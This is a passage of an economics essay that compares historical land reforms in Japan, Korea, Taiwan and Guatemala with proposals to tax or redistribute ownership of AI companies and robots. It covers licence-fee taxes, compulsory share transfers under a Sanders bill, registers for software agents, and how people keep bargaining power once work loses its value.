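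| Policy in the importing country | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Robots are easy to tax because they stand in British factories, but they earn little beyond their cost. The levy on AI revenue taxes the more profitable part of automated capital. Moving servers abroad barely reduces the levy, because it applies to value that companies earn in Britain. The owner can avoid it more effectively by recording the licence fee in a low-tax country. When this is easy, revenue from a full set of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and the foreign share of capital rises from 34 to 48 percent.

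The ranking of the policies is more reliable than the numbers. Wossnig assumes the size of the fee and notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money. In the basic model, foreign owners can spend their income only on British assets, which overstates how much they buy.

Importing countries could also support free models that anyone can run. Competition from these models would reduce the licence fee, just as a large supply of new farmland would have reduced rents. Foreign owners would then have less money to buy British companies, but there would be little licence income left to tax.

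Guatemala could take United Fruit's land because the land was in Guatemala, but Britain cannot order an American company to issue shares to the British public, although it could buy some at the market price. Compulsory share transfers are therefore open mainly to the few countries that host AI companies.

### What could push a government to act

An occupying army ordered Japan's land reform, and governments elsewhere in East Asia acted because they feared Communists who promised free land. No outside power can order the United States to share its AI wealth.

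Elections are the most likely substitute. Once farmers could vote, South Korea's Assembly set a lower price for land than the landlords' party wanted. Sanders introduced his bill while Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may help a similar bill, but no other senator has sponsored this one, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Elections also give owners time to prepare and lobby, which Japan's landlords largely lacked.

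Fear of unrest could push governments to act faster. In Wossnig's simulation, unemployment settles at 10 to 20 percent if new kinds of work replace old ones at a moderate rate, and rises much higher if they do not. The forecast is weak, because changing one poorly known assumption can shift it by more than 20 percentage points. Unemployment on that scale would still frighten most governments, but they would probably respond with cash, which reaches people sooner than shares and leaves ownership unchanged. Russia's experience after 1861 also suggests that a disappointing reform can increase unrest.

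Competition between states now mostly works against redistribution. Cold War rivals competed for the loyalty of farmers, but governments today compete for AI companies and their investment. Chinese laboratories that give away powerful models partly resemble the Communists who gave away land. South Vietnam's government concluded that it could not charge farmers for land while its enemy offered it for free, and American companies may find it similarly hard to charge high prices for their models. But a free model lets people use AI without giving them any share in the computers that run it.

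Importing countries face pressure from the United States, which treats digital taxes as discrimination against its companies. Wossnig recounts that the United States investigated several countries' taxes and prepared tariffs in response. Canada later repealed its digital tax, and India dropped a similar levy. Tariffs are far milder than the coup in Guatemala, but there too the US government had taken up an American company's claim. In Peru and Zimbabwe, owners backed by a foreign government or treaty recovered more than local owners did.

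### Registers of land, shares and machines

Land reform required officials to identify each owner and field, but a transfer of new shares does not, because issuing them dilutes every existing shareholder at once, including any who hide behind a nominee. The state needs to know only how many shares exist, so even a government with few officials could carry out the transfer.

The same simplicity leaves small owners without the protection that a land ceiling gave them. A worker with $10,000 of AI shares in a pension would lose about $5,000 under Sanders's bill, the same proportion as a billionaire. Most of the loss would still fall on the rich, who own most shares. To exempt small holdings, the government would need a register of the people who own shares through brokers and funds. Taiwan had to reorganize its land records by owner for the same reason.

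Deciding which companies count as AI companies is harder. Axios notes that the bill's definition would cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Thomson Reuters, the AI and non-AI parts of a divided company could not lend to each other or share directors. A company would still have a strong incentive to put its most valuable software in the untaxed part, as Korean landlords put fields into school foundations.

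Under the checks that *Sharing the Algorithm* proposes, the Treasury would write the definition and revise it as companies found loopholes. Officials could compare a company's tax return with what it had told investors, customers and journalists about its AI, and large buyers would have to report their purchases. The buyers' reports would partly fill the role that tenants had on Japan's village commissions, because buyers know the business and owe no tax on the sale.

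Machines themselves have no equivalent of a cadastre, the official register of land. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record for every robot or software agent above a certain size. This digital "passport" would list its legal owner, location, type of work, output, and use of energy and computing power. The owner, not the machine, would owe any tax.

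A second record would divide the value of each job between people and machines. One suggested method is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of joining. Suppose a worker alone would produce $40 of value, an AI system alone $20, and the two together $100. The worker adds $40 if she comes first and $80 if she comes second, so her share is $60 on average and the AI's is $40.

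That calculation depends on estimates of what each would have produced alone, and the company holds most of the data. Syed and colleagues want tamper-proof records, but these would preserve a company's false entries along with its true ones. Outsiders can't see what a server is doing the way villagers could see who was farming a field. Owners could also split one large software agent into many small ones below the threshold, as landlords split estates among relatives. The proposal includes a plan for testing the design, but no country has tried it. Data centres are much easier to register because they are large and use a great deal of electricity.

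### Bargaining power without work

Twentieth-century governments and rebels needed farmers. China's Communists wanted soldiers and grain from the villages, and the Viet Cong asked families who had received land to send a son to fight. Trammell and Ho describe a similar bargain in industrial countries. Employers needed skilled workers, and literacy and city life made it easier for those workers to organise, strike and demand the vote. If machines did the work and autonomous weapons did the fighting, most people would lose this leverage, and democracy might not last.

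Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, since welfare states already support many people who do not work. These payments continue partly because each rich taxpayer helps fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats on taxes, and expects to be punished for cheating too. This arrangement does not require the recipients to work.

A basic income requires the payers to keep expecting one another to comply. Trammell and Ho point out that, by the same logic, robot owners could support everyone else through gifts if each refused to co-operate with any owner who stopped giving. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end that arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Courts and elections back a basic income, so it is more secure than gifts, but only while the owners cannot ignore those institutions.

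The land reforms show that useful labour was not enough to protect property. China's Communists collectivised the land of the farmers who fed their cities and filled their army, and Guatemala's farmers could not stop the coup that reversed their land reform. Useful labour was not always necessary either. Japan's former landlords had lost their economic role long before parliament voted them further payments in 1965. Political influence explains those payments better than economic leverage does, and the same is probably true of many pensions.

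Neither history nor today's welfare states can show whether elections would still constrain governments if most people's work lost its value. Farmers went on producing food after every land reform, and pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers. This uncertainty is a reason to transfer ownership early, while employers and armies still need people. In Wossnig's simulation, the later a wealth tax starts, the more unequal the economy ends up, and the added inequality grows more than proportionally with the delay. The simulation leaves out politics, so it omits any bargaining power people might lose in the meantime.
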